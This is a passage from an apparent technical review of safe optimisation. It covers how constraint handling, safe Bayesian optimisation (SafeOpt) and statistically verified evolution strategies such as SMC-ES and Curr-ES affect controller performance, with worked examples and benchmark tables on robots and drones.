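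A free search that starts with 50 ones is about equally likely to move down to 40 ones or up to 100. From 40 ones, it can escape only by flipping at least 20 zeros at once, to reach 60 ones or more. That takes about 5 × 10^24 trials on average, so in practice about half of the free runs finish with a score of 60. Rejecting forbidden strings blocks the path down to 40 ones, so every run reaches 100, in at most about 1,200 trials on average, including those spent on forbidden strings.

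The optimum loss is zero here as well. The average free score U is about 80 and the constrained score B is 100, so an experimenter who compared only those two numbers would see the safety constraint raise performance by about 20 points. The constraint helped this search only because the poor peak happened to be unsafe. If the check had forbidden the other slope instead, the best safe score would have been 60.

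*Estimation of Hitting Time by Hitting Probability for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (He, Chong and Yao, 2025) proves a formula that explains both examples, for algorithms that never accept a worse score. The expected time to reach the optimum is the sum, over all lower scores, of the chance that the search ever lands on that score times the expected number of trials it then stays there. In the band example, rejection lengthens the stay at 50 ones from about 4 trials to about 10,900. In the slope example, rejection cuts the chance of visiting the poor peak from a half to zero, so the stay of 5 × 10^24 trials there no longer adds to the sum.

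An average like this can mislead when some runs get stuck and others don't. The free search in the slope example has an enormous expected runtime, yet half of its runs finish quickly. In *Usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search*, While and Hingston (2013) raise a similar objection to an earlier analysis of two test problems, which found that letting infeasible candidates persist could help or hinder depending on the landscape. They argue that the important effect is on the probability of finding the global optimum, not on the time complexity. That probability is also more useful to an engineer with a fixed budget.

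### Slow progress along the limit

A constraint can slow a search even when there is no band to cross. Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the (1+1) EA on LeadingOnes with Constraints*, study a problem in which a string's fitness is the number of ones before its first zero. They allow at most B ones in the whole string, where B is a fixed limit and not the search's score. The best permitted string has B ones followed by zeros, so there is an optimum loss of n − B. There is also a delay. Without the constraint, the (1+1) EA needs a number of trials proportional to n². With it, they prove, the expected number grows in proportion to

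n² + n(n − B) log B

The constraint slows the search by a factor of about log n if B is half of n, but the extra term no longer matters if B is very close to n.

The delay comes from strays, which are 1-bits beyond the first zero that add nothing to fitness but use up the allowance. Suppose n = 100 and B = 50, and the string has 49 leading 1-bits and one stray. Adding the fiftieth leading 1-bit would bring the total to 51, which the check forbids. The search can drop the stray first, which takes about 270 trials. It then has room for another 1-bit, but only one position is right and 50 would produce a new stray, so it usually picks up another stray within a few trials and has to start again. It can also make both changes in one mutation, with a chance of about 1 in 27,000 per trial. Taking all these moves together, the fiftieth leading 1-bit requires about 9,300 trials on average.

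Friedrich and colleagues prove that a small change to selection removes the delay without changing the safe set or the treatment of unsafe strings. If two strings have the same number of leading ones, selection keeps the one with fewer ones overall. New strays then cannot persist, so the last bit in the example takes about 540 trials and the whole run again takes time on the order of n². An engineer might similarly favor, among equally fast racing cars, the one that keeps farther from the wall, though the proof covers only bit strings.

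They also studied noisy checks in experiments. Each 1-bit in the string carried a random weight, redrawn at every evaluation, and the total weight had to stay under the limit. A string with B ones fails this check about half the time, and when it does, the (1+1) EA replaces it with a worse string. With ten parents instead of one, nearly the whole population settled at B − 2 leading ones, just far enough from the limit to pass most of the time. A safety check that draws its test scenarios at random could eliminate the best controller in a small population in the same way, after a single unlucky draw.

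### Exponential time and tiny losses

In *Runtime Analysis of Single- and Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms for Chance Constrained Optimization*, Neumann and Witt (2022) prove a much worse result for the (1+1) EA. The algorithm must choose at least k of n items with uncertain costs, while minimising the expected total cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Half of the items are slightly cheaper on average, and the other half are less variable. With k = 0.51n, the best choice takes all of the less variable items and a few of the cheaper ones.

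Among selections of exactly k items, the penalty for variability makes the score worst when 48% of the items are the cheap kind, and the score improves on either side of that point. A random start contains about half of each kind, slightly more than 48% cheap items, so the search moves steadily toward the selection with all of the cheap items, which is not the best one. To escape, it would have to exchange a fixed fraction of the selection in one mutation. With a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, the time to find the best selection is exponential in n. The requirement to choose at least k items creates this trap, because without it the search would drop items until none were left.

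However, the trap barely affects the score. For n = 100, the selection where the search gets stuck scores about 0.02 worse than the best one, on a total of about 510,000. Runtime theorems usually count the trials until the search finds the exact optimum, so the search loss can be negligible even when the proven time is exponential. An engineer who would accept 99.9% of the best score can't conclude much from such a proof. In the band example, by contrast, the stuck search loses half the score.

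To fix this, Neumann and Witt keep many selections at once, each with a different balance between expected cost and variance. This algorithm finds the best selection in polynomial expected time if the number of stored selections stays polynomial. They also analyse a variant that doesn't need this condition because it stores at most n² selections.

### Keeping safe and unsafe candidates side by side

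The two 100-bit examples need opposite treatments, and a designer seldom knows which one a real task resembles. A compromise is Pareto optimisation, which treats the amount of violation as a second objective. The search then discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on both fitness and violation. It can therefore keep both a fast unsafe controller and a slower safe one, and at the end it returns the best controller with no violation.

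Suppose every forbidden string in the examples counts as one violation. The search then stores at most two strings, one safe and one forbidden, and picks its parent from them at random. In the band example, it crosses the band in about 51 trials with single-bit steps, compared with 28 for a search that ignores the band and about 12,000 for rejection. In the slope example, the forbidden string may get stuck at the poor peak, but the safe one keeps climbing and reaches 100 in at most about 2,400 trials on average. In both examples, the search needs only about twice as many trials as the method we would choose if we knew the landscape.

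In *On Constrained Boolean Pareto Optimization*, Qian, Yu and Zhou prove results of this type for two large classes of problems. They compare Pareto optimisation with a penalty method on the worst case in each class. The first class includes linking a set of towns with the cheapest possible cables. Here Pareto optimisation finds the best network faster, by a factor that grows with the size of the problem. The second class involves choosing items that reach a required level of coverage at low cost, for instance when placing sensors. These problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all of them exactly in polynomial time, and Qian and colleagues require only a solution within a certain factor of the lowest cost. Pareto optimisation finds one in expected time polynomial in the number of items and of distinct coverage levels, whereas the penalty method can take exponential time.

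The proof depends on keeping infeasible candidates. The search first finds the empty selection, which costs nothing and violates the requirement the most. It then adds one good item at a time. In the cable example, adding the right cable to the cheapest useful three-cable network gives the cheapest useful four-cable network. Every network before the last leaves some town unconnected, so rejecting infeasible candidates would discard them all. The Pareto method keeps them because each is the cheapest at its level of violation.

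This route exists because, in both classes, adding good items one by one leads to a good complete solution. Nobody has shown that this is true of controllers. For example, a car that hits the wall three times a lap isn't necessarily one step away from the best car that hits it twice. The comparison also covers only the hardest problem in each class, so the penalty method may do just as well on easier ones.

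The theory is less decisive about repair. He and colleagues applied their formula to the knapsack problem, in which an algorithm chooses the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit. They compared feasibility rules with greedy repair of overweight selections and found that neither was consistently faster.

### When every trial has to be safe

Pareto optimisation has to evaluate unsafe candidates, so it cannot be used when the safety budget is zero. If the search may run only candidates that it can certify as safe in advance, the set it can reach has a formal definition. The best-known algorithm built around this set is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses the model to choose the next one. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn et al., 2024) describes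 SafeOpt in detail.

A candidate counts as safe if its score is at least some threshold h. The search begins with one or more candidates that the engineer knows to be safe. It also needs a number L, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the score can change. If two candidates are a distance d apart, their scores differ by at most L·d. For every candidate, the model supplies a lower and an upper bound on the score. SafeOpt then adds a new candidate x to its safe set if some candidate s already in the set satisfies

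lower bound at s − L × (distance from s to x) ≥ h

With h = 0, L = 2 and a lower bound of 3 at s, the rule certifies everything within 1.5 units of s. If the engineer sets L to 4 as a precaution, the radius shrinks to 0.75.

SafeOpt tests only certified candidates that might have the best score or might allow it to certify new candidates. Among these, it runs the one whose score is most uncertain. Fiedler and colleagues explain that, with correctly set parameters, SafeOpt converges to the "safely reachable maximum" and avoids unsafe trials, both with a high probability that the user chooses in advance.

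That maximum can be well below S, because the rule can't cross a gap in the safe set. If it certifies x from s, it also certifies every point on the straight line between them, since those points are closer to s. When the bounds are valid and the settings vary continuously, SafeOpt therefore never leaves the connected piece of the safe set where it started. Suppose a controller has one adjustable setting, and its score forms two hills, with peaks of 5 and 9, separated by a dip below the threshold. If the known safe setting is on the lower hill, SafeOpt finishes at 5. The optimum loss is zero and the search loss is 4, however many more trials are run. Bitwise mutation with rejection could in principle cross any gap, but only by running candidates that hadn't been shown to be safe.

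The same restriction applies to an evolutionary algorithm that certifies children by their distance from safe parents, as the safe version of CMA-ES described earlier is meant to do. Larger mutations don't help, because the algorithm isn't allowed to run a child outside the certified region.

### Crossing a gap with a backup controller

A search can cross such a gap without unsafe trials if it can interrupt them. SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event with one score, but a real trial unfolds over time, and a system under a bad controller usually passes through recoverable states before it fails. The search can therefore run an uncertified controller, monitor the state, and switch to a backup controller while recovery is still possible. If the trial ends without a switch, the certified region can then grow from the new controller as well. In the two-hill example, one successful trial on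 the higher hill is enough to make the peak of 9 reachable.

This approach uses the safety filter during exploration. A perfect filter makes every trial safe, so it no longer matters whether the safe controllers form one connected set.

The method replaces assumptions about how the score varies between controllers with assumptions about states. The system has to measure its state quickly and accurately enough to detect danger in time, and the backup has to work from every state where it might take over. An uninterrupted trial shows only that the new controller was safe from that starting state and under those disturbances. A drone that hovers safely in still air may drift into a wall in wind, so for noisy systems one success is evidence of safety but doesn't guarantee it.

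### SafeOpt's guarantees in practice

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the bounds around the model's predictions, which lie β standard deviations from the predicted score. If β is too small, the true score can fall outside the bounds and the algorithm may certify an unsafe candidate, but if β is too large, the certified region barely grows. Suppose h is 0 and L is 2, as before, and the model predicts a score of 3 for some candidate with a standard deviation of 1. With β = 2, the lower bound is 1 and the rule certifies everything within half a unit of that candidate. Raising β to 3 reduces the lower bound to 0, and the rule certifies nothing new.

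The theory provides a formula for a valid β, but Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants up to 2024 had used a heuristic instead, usually a constant. The theoretical safety guarantee therefore doesn't apply to those implementations, though this doesn't mean that they caused accidents. It is also harder to tell how much performance SafeOpt gives up for safety, since a heuristic β may have raised the measured performance by allowing risk that nobody counted.

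Engineers have reason to avoid the formula because valid bounds tend to be conservative and can prevent exploration entirely. The bounds also require an upper limit on the score function's norm, which measures the function's size and complexity within the class of functions the model assumes. Fiedler and colleagues consider this limit very hard to derive from what an engineer can reasonably know beforehand.

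They propose a version that certifies candidates using only L and a known limit on the measurement noise. In their experiments it was safe and outperformed the existing method on several classes of functions. SafeOpt also works on a finite list of candidates, which becomes very long when there are many settings. A grid of ten values for each of six settings has a million entries. They therefore offer a second variant for problems with a moderate number of settings. Both versions still need a correct L, because the rule may certify a controller that crashes if the score can change faster than the engineer assumed.

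## Experiments on test problems with forbidden regions

A trial on an artificial test problem takes a fraction of a second, so an experimenter can repeat a search many times. The best possible score is also often known. In most of the experiments below, the best candidate is safe, so any shortfall from that score is search loss.

### Unsafe trials that destroy equipment

In *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments*, Allmendinger and Knowles (2011) imagined engineers evolving control software for small medical robots that a patient swallows. The engineers have a fixed number of prototypes, and bad software can destroy the prototype that runs it. In the simulation, a candidate whose fitness falls below a threshold is lethal, and losing it shrinks the population by one for the rest of the run.

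The candidates were 50-bit strings on NKα landscapes. A string's fitness is the average of 50 contributions, one from each bit. Each contribution is random and depends on the bit's own value and the values of K other bits. With K = 0, the search can optimise each bit separately. As K rises, a single flip changes more contributions, and the landscape has more local peaks. The parameter α sets how unevenly influence is spread among the bits. At α = 0 all bits are equally likely to affect others, while at α = 2 a few bits affect a large share of the rest, so flipping one of them can greatly reduce a good string's fitness.

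Each run started from 1,000 random strings. The best 30 formed the first population, and the score of the 250th best became the lethal threshold, so about three quarters of random strings were lethal. A run could last up to 200 generations, or 6,000 trials, and Allmendinger and Knowles averaged their results over 100 runs per setting.

They compared three kinds of search. The first was a genetic algorithm that draws a few candidates at random and makes the fittest of them a parent; drawing more candidates favours the best ones more strongly. The second copied only the fittest candidate in the population. The third ran 30 independent hill-climbers, each of which moved to its mutant if the mutant was at least as fit. These are some of the average best scores on a rugged landscape with K = 10 and α = 2, without crossover:

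| Search | Mutation | Nothing lethal | Lethal threshold | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbers | Each bit flips with probability 1% | 0.7438 | 0.6568 | 0.0870 |
| Parents drawn at random | Two bits flip | 0.7383 | 0.6637 | 0.0746 |
| Parents drawn at random | One bit flips | 0.7317 | 0.6918 | 0.0399 |
| Parents are the best of four | One bit flips | 0.7275 | 0.7072 | 0.0203 |
| Only the fittest reproduces | One bit flips | 0.7207 | 0.7102 | 0.0105 |
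| Random sampling | – | 0.6524 | 0.6320 | 0.0204 |

The ranking of the five evolutionary searches reversed completely. With randomly drawn parents, flipping two bits instead of one raised the score when nothing was lethal and lowered it when the threshold applied. A larger mutation produces a string farther from a parent that has already survived, so it is more likely to be lethal. Crossover was usually harmful for the same reason. Allmendinger and Knowles attribute the hill-climbers' collapse to the climbers' independence, which spreads them widely over the landscape. Their pseudocode suggests another cause, since a lethal mutant removes its whole hill-climber, including the parent, whereas the genetic algorithm keeps the best strings it has found.

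The measured loss depends on which searches we compare. The hill-climbers lost 0.0870, but an engineer who knew about the threshold wouldn't use them. The best free search scored 0.7438 and the best lethal search scored 0.7102, a gap of 0.0336, so changing the search recovered about 60% of the hill-climbers' loss. Unrestricted random sampling reached 0.6524, so the best lethal search kept about 63% of the best free search's improvement over random sampling. On a smoother landscape, with K = 4, the figure was about 89%.

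These gaps are differences between two searches, U − B, because an NKα landscape is random and has no formula for its maximum. They combine two effects, since a lethal trial both excludes a candidate and uses up a prototype. The loss of prototypes probably had a large effect. On the most rugged and uneven landscapes, a conventional genetic algorithm ran out of candidates after about 25 of its 200 generations, so it used at most about 750 of its 6,000 trials. A version that discarded lethal candidates but replaced the lost prototypes would have separated the two effects.

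With the total number of trials fixed at 6,000, large populations that ran for few generations did better under the threshold than small populations that ran for many. Allmendinger and Knowles conclude that engineers should spend money on more prototypes rather than on longer testing. They also trained an algorithm to change its own settings during a run. One successful policy was to take more risks only near the end, when the surviving prototypes had little left to do, and only if enough of the population remained.

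### Evolution against safe Bayesian optimisation

Kim and colleagues knew of no further evolutionary work on the problem between 2011 and their 2022 benchmark. Meanwhile, machine-learning researchers had developed SafeOpt and several variants. The benchmark was the first to compare the two approaches directly. Kim and colleagues gave each of six algorithms 100 trials on problems with two adjustable settings, and repeated each run 20 times.

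One evolutionary algorithm used violation avoidance, a method from 2009. Before running a new candidate, it finds the nearest candidate already tried. If that neighbour was unsafe, the algorithm discards the new candidate and generates another. A second evolutionary algorithm ignored safety. The other four algorithms were SafeOpt, a variant called Safe-UCB that runs the candidate with the highest optimistic estimate among those certified as safe, and modified versions of both. The modified versions don't use the Lipschitz constant and accept any candidate whose predicted lower bound is above the threshold.

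Styblinski–Tang, the harder of the two test functions, has four peaks at the corners of a square. Its formula gives their heights as about 50, 64, 64 and 78. Kim and colleagues forbade the lowest-scoring 65% or 75% of the settings. At 65%, a safe path still connects the three highest peaks, but at 75% no safe path connects any two peaks.

When all the known safe settings lay around the lowest peak, no algorithm escaped it, so each had a search loss of at least 28 points. The safety constraint can't fully explain this for the evolutionary algorithms, because the algorithm that ignored safety also got stuck. A typical mutation changed a setting by about 0.1, while neighbouring peaks are more than 5 units apart.

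The evolutionary algorithms did better when they started with safe settings around both of the middle peaks. They could then reach the highest peak even when the forbidden region surrounded it. Crossover probably explains this. It takes each setting from one parent or the other, and the highest peak combines the first setting of one middle peak with the second setting of the other, so a single crossover can jump over the forbidden region. This function happens to allow that, but the settings of real controllers seldom combine so neatly.

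The evolutionary algorithms also found better scores with 75% of the space forbidden than with 65%. But the experimenters drew the starting settings from the safe region, so a stricter threshold gave every run a better start. The algorithm that ignored safety improved as well, which suggests that the starting points were responsible.

With no limit on unsafe trials, the evolutionary algorithms generally made more unsafe trials than the Bayesian methods. The main exception was modified Safe-UCB, which also made many. In most cases, violation avoidance made only slightly fewer unsafe trials than ignoring safety did. With a safety budget of zero, violation avoidance did far worse on the four-peak function because most of its runs ended early. The two modified Bayesian methods did best there, although modified SafeOpt tended to settle on a nearby peak.

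On the other function, which has a single peak, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB were the most efficient under a zero budget. Kim and colleagues had given them a Lipschitz constant calculated from the function, which an engineer with an unknown system would not have. On the four-peak function, a constant calculated the same way made both algorithms so cautious that they barely improved on their starting points, because the function's edges are much steeper than its safe regions.

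### Predicting safety before each trial

The safe version of CMA-ES followed in 2024. CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves, stretches and shrinks the distribution toward the better ones. The method in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* certifies candidates as safe by their distance from known safe ones. It also uses a form of repair, moving any candidate outside the certified region to the nearest point inside it before the trial. The algorithm uses a model of the last five generations to estimate how steeply safety can change, and it raises this estimate after any unsafe trial, which shrinks the certified region.

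In the first experiment, a candidate was unsafe if it scored worse than half of all random candidates. With five settings, more than 75% of the runs of the safe version of CMA-ES had no unsafe trials. With 20 settings, it made some unsafe trials in the first few generations on two test functions, probably because the model had too little data. It was slower than ordinary CMA-ES on one function and faster on another. It was faster because safe candidates were by definition the better-scoring half, so moving a candidate into the safe region also tended to improve its score. A rule that kept a racing car away from walls would speed up the search in this way only if cars near walls were also slow.

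The second experiment placed the limit exactly at the best candidate, so the search had to approach the limit while avoiding unsafe trials. The typical run of the safe version had no unsafe trials on any of the functions. It usually needed more trials to reach a given score, and almost twice as many in the worst case. Safety therefore mainly slowed the search, which lowers performance if the budget runs out before the search catches up. CMA-ES with violation avoidance failed on two of the functions.

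Four of the five authors extended the idea to bit strings in *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026). They start from an algorithm that stores, for each bit, the probability of setting it to 1. It generates two strings at a time and shifts the probabilities toward the better one. The safe version first moves any string it can't certify as safe to a nearby one that it can.

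One of their constraints conflicts with the score. In a string of 50 bits, at most six of the last 12 may be ones, although every additional one improves the score. The best possible scores follow directly from the formulas, so we can calculate the optimum loss for each of their four test functions:

| Fitness | Optimum loss |
|---|---|
| Number of ones | 6 of 50, or 12% |
| Ones before the first zero | 6 of 50, or 12% |
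| Value as a binary number, last bits worth most | About 1.5% |
| Value as a binary number, last bits worth least | Less than one part in a trillion |

The safe set is the same in all four rows, but the loss ranges from 12% to almost nothing because the forbidden combinations involve bits that matter a lot in one task and hardly at all in another.

The safe algorithm found the best safe string on these functions. The competing versions, one with violation avoidance and one with feasibility rules, generally had to stop because they reached the cap of 100 unsafe trials. Their poor final scores are therefore partly due to the cap, and don't show what feasibility rules could achieve without it. Under another constraint, which favoured the same bits as the score, the competing versions improved as fast as the safe algorithm on two of the functions but made unsafe trials early on. The safe algorithm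 made no unsafe trials, though on one 50-bit problem it ran out of trials before finding the best string.

Too much caution also reduced performance. When Uchida and colleagues let the algorithm build its safe region from a much larger store of earlier strings, the algorithm overestimated how steeply safety could change. The certified region therefore stopped short of the true limit, and the search set more of the last bits to zero than the constraint required. The recommended version caps the steepness estimate so that the region always includes the neighbours of at least one known safe string. This prevents the search from stalling, but the algorithm will sometimes evaluate strings that the uncapped estimate can't certify as safe.

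We should not expect the same safety record from evolved controllers, because a small mutation can abruptly change how safe they are. The 2024 paper leaves such abrupt safety functions, along with all realistic problems, to future work. Both algorithms also received exact measurements of how unsafe each trial was, whereas a drone test may show only that the drone crashed.

### Keeping unsafe candidates in the search

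When unsafe trials are harmless, the search can use them as stepping stones. The feasibility rules described earlier keep unsafe candidates only until enough safe ones are available, but several other procedures keep unsafe candidates longer.

Stochastic ranking makes the comparison partly random. If both candidates are safe, the fitter one wins. Otherwise, the algorithm compares them by fitness with a fixed probability, often 45%, and by violation the rest of the time. In the earlier example, rejection needs about 12,000 trials to cross a band of forbidden strings, while a one-parent search with this rule would need about 66. In the example with a forbidden slope, the search would sometimes go down to the poor peak but climb back within a few thousand trials on average, because the random comparisons let it accept worse scores.

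FI-2Pop (feasible–infeasible two-population) instead keeps safe and unsafe candidates in separate populations. It selects safe candidates for higher fitness and unsafe ones for smaller violations. Each child joins one population or the other depending on whether it is safe itself, so an unsafe parent can produce safe children without having to outscore a safe candidate.

Constrained novelty search usually keeps the same two populations but rewards safe candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It may reward unsafe candidates for either novelty or smaller violations. Constrained MAP-Elites sorts candidates into the cells of a grid by behaviour, such as a car's average speed and how sharply it turns, so a slow but unusual car doesn't have to compete with a fast one. Each cell holds its best safe candidates and, separately, its least unsafe ones. These methods are meant to produce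 a varied collection of safe candidates, so the single best score measures only part of their success.

Viability evolution starts with limits loose enough to include the whole first population and tightens them until they match the real requirement. A candidate survives while it stays within the current limits. The method is similar to the tightening arm in the four-arm comparison, except that it selects candidates by survival instead of by a combined score.

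Most of these procedures need to know how badly a candidate failed, but that information can also mislead the search. *Classification based linear surrogate modeling of constraints* (2025) tested a method that models the constraints using only whether candidates pass or fail. This model replaced the true violation in an augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts its penalty weights during the run. The pass-or-fail version solved classes of problems that the original could not. A pass-or-fail check is therefore not always a handicap, provided that the search builds a model from the failures instead of discarding them.

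*Quantifying the Impact of Boundary Constraint Handling Methods on Differential Evolution* (Boks, Kononova and Wang, 2021) is the largest comparison of discarding and repairing, but it concerns a much simpler kind of constraint, limits on individual variables, such as a setting that must lie between −5 and 5. Differential evolution often overshoots such limits because it creates candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third. Boks, Kononova and Wang combined 28 versions of the algorithm with 13 treatments of invalid candidates and ran each combination 100 times on 24 functions with 30 variables.

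Redrawing the candidate until it was valid ranked first 38 times across the five groups of functions, more than any other treatment, though no treatment was best everywhere. Replacing an invalid candidate with an existing valid one ranked first 24 times, but it was often among the worst choices on the simplest group of functions. The plain death penalty ranked first 11 times, ten of them on that same group. Redrawing may not work as well for safety constraints, because the algorithm could redraw up to 100 times with almost no computation, whereas a safety check on a network usually requires a full trial.

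Boks and colleagues also counted the invalid candidates, whose share reached 93% even among the best-performing combinations. Kononova, Vermetten and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of being constrained*, cite this figure, report similar results of their own, and ask whether the optimiser or the treatment of invalid candidates determines where such a search goes. They also explain how the share can get so high. If each of n variables breaks its limits with probability p, a candidate is invalid with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 variables, a probability of only 8.5% per variable makes 93% of candidates invalid.

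So a search can perform well even when most of the candidates it generates are invalid, at least if detecting them takes little computation. Kononova and colleagues note that some algorithms also use the scores of invalid candidates, and they question whether it is fair to compare these with algorithms that don't. Those scores may be impossible to obtain on physical equipment. If 93% of a search's trials were unsafe and each unsafe trial destroyed a robot, a laboratory that could lose at most ten robots would reach that limit after about 11 trials.

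## Experiments that evolve controllers under a safety check

A controller may be safe from one starting position and crash from another, whereas a test function gives a candidate the same score every time. Researchers who evolve controllers therefore have to decide how many situations a controller must survive before it counts as safe. In the experiments below, the search itself ran in simulators, where an unsafe trial only uses computing time.

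### Evolution and verification in one loop

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines an evolution strategy with statistical model checking, which tests a controller on random scenarios until the results support a claim about its failure rate. Each scenario is a starting state plus a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise.

An evolution strategy of this kind keeps one network instead of a population. In each iteration, SMC-ES draws a set of random changes to the network's weights. For each change it builds two copies, one with the change added and one with it subtracted. It runs the copies on the scenarios where the current network does worst and scores each copy with an augmented Lagrangian:

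return − λ × violation − (μ/2) × violation²

The algorithm adjusts λ and μ during the run according to the copies' average performance and violations. It then moves the network toward the higher-scoring copy of each pair, and farther when the scores differ more. Suppose λ = 2 and μ = 1. A copy with a return of 90 and a violation of 4 scores 90 − 8 − 8 = 74. Its mirror image has a return of 80 and no violation, so it scores 80, and the network moves toward it.

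Unsafe copies therefore still guide the search, but the algorithm saves a network as its best so far only if the network has no violations on any scenario in the current list.

Verification follows the loop described earlier, in which failed random scenarios join the list and the search restarts. A network fails a scenario if it commits a violation or its return falls below a promised minimum. If the network passes verification, Curcio and colleagues can claim with 99% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of scenarios. A network that failed in exactly 1% of scenarios would pass 459 in a row only about 1% of the time, so a run of 459 without a failure would be enough to support the claim. Curcio and colleagues report runs of well over 1,000. The extra length is useful because every failed verification leads to another attempt, which gives a bad network another chance to pass by luck.

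This check accepts some networks that aren't perfectly safe, so the best score among networks that pass (C) can be higher than the best score among perfectly safe networks (S). Curcio and colleagues likewise describe the best certified return as an optimistic estimate of the best return under perfect safety.

### The price of a speed limit

Curcio and colleagues always ran SMC-ES with a safety requirement, but they tested it with and without a speed limit. In the first set of tasks, simulated walking robots received more reward for moving faster and were not allowed to fall. The second set added a strict speed limit. The evolved scores below are the promised minimum returns. The last column shows the average return of whichever gradient-based safe learning method had the fewest violations on that robot.

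| Robot | Evolved, no speed limit | Evolved, speed limit | Gradient method, speed limit (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 6,288 | 6,621 (0) |
| Ant | 6,505 | 3,016 | 3,157 (3.6) |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 3,099 | 3,072 (3.7) |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 1,574 | 1,716 (5.4) |
| HalfCheetah | – | 2,956 | 3,025 (0) |
| Swimmer | – | 158 | 60 (17.3) |

The evolved networks had no violations in verification. On the four robots scored both with and without the speed limit, the limit lowered the promised return by 49% to 58%. Most of this drop is probably a loss in the best achievable return, because the task rewards speed that the limit forbids. As in the earlier braking example, a better search could recover little of it. The scores also include a bonus for staying upright. If that bonus is the same with and without the limit, the score from movement fell by an even larger percentage.

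This comparison has two weaknesses. The tasks come from different benchmark collections, so their rewards may differ in other ways. The robots in the first set also had to avoid falling, so the comparison measures the effect of the speed limit but not of the whole safety requirement.

Under the speed limit, the evolved networks' promised minimums were at most about 8% below the gradient methods' averages on four robots and above them on two. A network's average is at least as high as its minimum, so the table may understate how well the evolved networks performed. Two gradient methods had no violations, but their test was much weaker, with ten evaluations per training seed.

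Curcio and colleagues also ran a test similar to the end-check arm. They took 25 pretrained networks from a public collection and tried to verify only that the robots didn't fall. Six networks passed. Among the networks trained with augmented random search, the method in the collection most similar to SMC-ES, those for Ant and Hopper passed and the one for Walker2d failed. The collection had no Humanoid network trained with this method. On Ant and Hopper, a check for falls would have accepted the networks that this unconstrained search chose, so it would not have lowered the search's score. Curcio and colleagues report only passes and failures for this test, so we can't tell how much the check would reduce the return on Walker2d.

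On Humanoid without the speed limit, the guaranteed minimum of 12,240 was higher than the best average from ten ordinary reinforcement learning methods, which was 11,888. On Ant, the best of those methods averaged 10,133, compared with 6,505 for the evolved network. Neither result is much evidence about the safety check, because the computing budgets were so different. SMC-ES used about 10,900 processor-hours on Humanoid, while the reinforcement learning methods with listed times took between 5 and 20 hours on one graphics card.

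### Enlarging the verified region

A certificate covers only the region of starting states that the verifier sampled from. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) presents Curr-ES, which enlarges this region step by step. Curr-ES begins with a region certified as safe using a simplified linear model of the machine. The region is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one axis for each dimension of the state. Once a network passes verification there, Curr-ES lengthens one axis and tries to adapt the network until it passes again. If that fails, the algorithm goes back to the last verified network and never lengthens that axis again. It stops when it can't lengthen any axis.

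They tested Curr-ES on two simulated machines with limits on position, speed and angle. Cartpole is a cart on a rail that must balance a pole, and the quadrotor must fly to a point and hover. The comparison methods were versions of soft actor-critic (SAC). These are the results for the original regions:

| Method | Cartpole: unsafe scenarios | Cartpole: lowest return | Quadrotor: unsafe scenarios | Quadrotor: lowest return |
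|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES | 0% | 453 | 0% | 448 |
| Curr-ES trained with noise | 0% | 446 | 0% | 477 |
| SAC, no constraint | 13.66% | 8 | 8.58% | 285 |
| SAC, reward shaped for stability | 2.57% | 11 | 5.26% | 15 |
| SAC, Lagrangian penalty | 2.55% | 10 | 47.62% | 128 |
| SAC added to a linear controller | 4.97% | 11 | 14.60% | 36 |

On the quadrotor, SAC with a Lagrangian penalty for violations was unsafe more than five times as often as SAC with no constraint. Adding a constraint to the objective evidently doesn't guarantee a safer controller.

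We can't tell from the returns in this table how much the safety check lowered performance, because the unconstrained method, SAC, differs from Curr-ES in its whole search algorithm and not just in the check. The lowest return also depends on a single scenario, so a network that nearly always performs well can still have a lowest return of 8. An unconstrained evolution arm would have been easy to add by setting λ and μ to zero and skipping verification.

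By the end, the verified region was 6.14 times its original size on Cartpole and 224.04 times on the quadrotor. Cartpole's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has twelve, so if both figures are volumes, the region's axes grew by about 57% on average in both cases.

The larger region of starting states hardly changed the guaranteed return, which fell from 453 to 448 on Cartpole and rose from 448 to 460 on the quadrotor. Enlarging the region can't improve a fixed network's worst case, so the rise most likely came from the additional training. That would mean some search loss remained when the search first passed verification.

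Curcio and colleagues then compared the linear controller with both evolved networks on a physical Cartpole, from three starting positions, with and without a strong fan blowing. The linear controller's returns were between 964 and 970, the ordinary Curr-ES network's between 980 and 988, and the noise-trained network's between 987 and 996. Training with noise, a harder condition, lowered the promised return in simulation slightly, by 7 points, but produced the best real return in all six settings. On the real quadrotor, the linear controller failed with the fan on, while the noise-trained network followed the course most smoothly.

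Curcio and colleagues also tested networks saved after the first stage, before the verified region had grown. On the quadrotor, both failed in a more realistic simulator. They conclude that a large verified region is essential for moving from simulation to reality. But the final networks had also trained for longer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of longer training from that of a larger region.

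Curr-ES took about 2.5 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores for Cartpole, while the SAC methods took about 4 hours on one core.

### Small networks and a failed flight

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* applies Curr-ES to networks small enough for a cheap microcontroller. It tests five network sizes, from two hidden layers of 2 neurons to two layers of 32, with the controller acting 50 or 100 times a second. It also tests adding each network's output to that of a fixed linear controller, so the network only has to learn corrections. Each cell below gives the number of sizes that passed verification and the average of the lowest returns across all five.

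| Task | Evolution | Evolution plus linear controller | Lagrangian SAC | Lagrangian SAC plus linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, 50 Hz | 5 of 5, 462 | 5 of 5, 457 | 0 of 5, 7 | 3 of 5, 252 |
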